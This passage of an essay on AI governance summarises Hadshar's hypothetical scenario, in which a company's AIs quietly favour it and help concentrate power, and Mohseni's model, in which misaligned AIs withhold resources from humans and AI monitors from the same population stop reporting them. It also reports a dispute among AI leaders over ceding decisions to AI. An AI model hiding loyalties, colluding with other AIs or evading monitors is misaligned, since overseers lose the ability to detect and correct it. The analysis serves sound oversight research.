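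Hadshar describes an imaginary future in which a safeguard helps to concentrate power. To stay ahead of China, the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The president later tries to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind the country's AI. The council's models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse, people's personal AI advisers defend the merger, and the president's attempt fails. The leading company's AIs have been quietly favouring that company all along.

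This scenario is hypothetical, and Hadshar notes that it could be prevented: rival companies might keep selling similar models to everyone, and most people in power would lose out if a rival took control. Hadshar thinks that auditing AIs for hidden loyalties and improving security inside AI companies are promising. The European code names concentration of power only as an example of a risk to consider, while manipulation is one of the four risks that companies must assess.

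Chip suppliers need to act together so that an AI can't play them off against each other, but the more closely they coordinate, the more power they have over everyone else. Requiring several independent governments to approve important decisions would help limit that power, but it would also slow decisions and make it more likely that one government leaves to make its own deal.

### Monitors that misaligned AIs can't join

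People will probably deal with many AIs, and companies will copy some more than others. Mohseni's Theorem 7 covers the case where AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. An aligned AI gives some of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps everything and grows faster unless somebody penalises it. The penalty could come from a monitor, a developer who retires the AI, or customers who leave.

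Misaligned AIs spread if

(chance of detection) × (fraction of resources lost when caught) < (fraction aligned AIs give to humans)

Suppose aligned AIs give humans 20% of their resources, and a misaligned AI loses half of what it has when caught. Monitors then need to catch more than 40% of misaligned AIs to stop them from spreading.

The result is worse if the monitors are AIs from the same population. As misaligned AIs become more common, more of the monitors are misaligned and stop reporting, so detection gets worse, which lets misaligned AIs spread further. The table shows the results for different detection rates.

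| Detection rate when all monitors are aligned | Expected loss | With outside monitors, misaligned AIs | With AI monitors, misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Spread | Spread |
| 50% | 25% | Die out | Die out only if they start below 20% of the population |
| 80% | 40% | Die out | Die out only if they start below 50% |
| 100% | 50% | Die out | Die out only if they start below 60% |

Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. Human monitors would qualify, but they might catch very few misaligned superintelligent AIs. Harsher penalties can partly make up for this. If a misaligned AI lost everything when caught, monitors would need to catch only a little over 20%. Growth could also help. If humans could live well on 2% of the AIs' resources, and aligned AIs gave them only that much, a penalty of half would work with a detection rate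 just above 4%.

In one of Mohseni's simulations, AIs become a thousand times more capable while gaining independence and bargaining power. If the mix of AIs stays fixed, people's average payoff falls below its pre-AI level once capability reaches about 180. With fast selection, the payoff falls below that level at a capability of about 7, even with some monitoring. This result depends on Mohseni's assumption that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Developers could reverse it by copying only AIs that treated people well, if they could tell which ones did.

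### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

How much leverage people keep will depend partly on which decisions they hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

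Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI doing a task such as driving a car is different from one governing society. Axios stood by its report.

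In public, the leaders of all three companies favour human control. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but a society could cross the line one task at a time. In Hadshar's story, the AIs draft proposals, assess risks and summarise the news, each of which is a task. It may be more useful to ask whether people could take a decision back. A city that lets AI drive its buses can dismiss the AI while it still has human drivers, but once they have gone, its disagreement point is having no bus service.

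The British government wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for this on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

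An agreement between governments could stop countries from undercutting each other, which no national law can do. But a government that expected its rivals to cheat would be tempted to let its own AIs decide more, because human approval takes time. The agreement would therefore need inspections, perhaps of data centres, and governments would have to arrange these while AIs still needed something governments could withhold.
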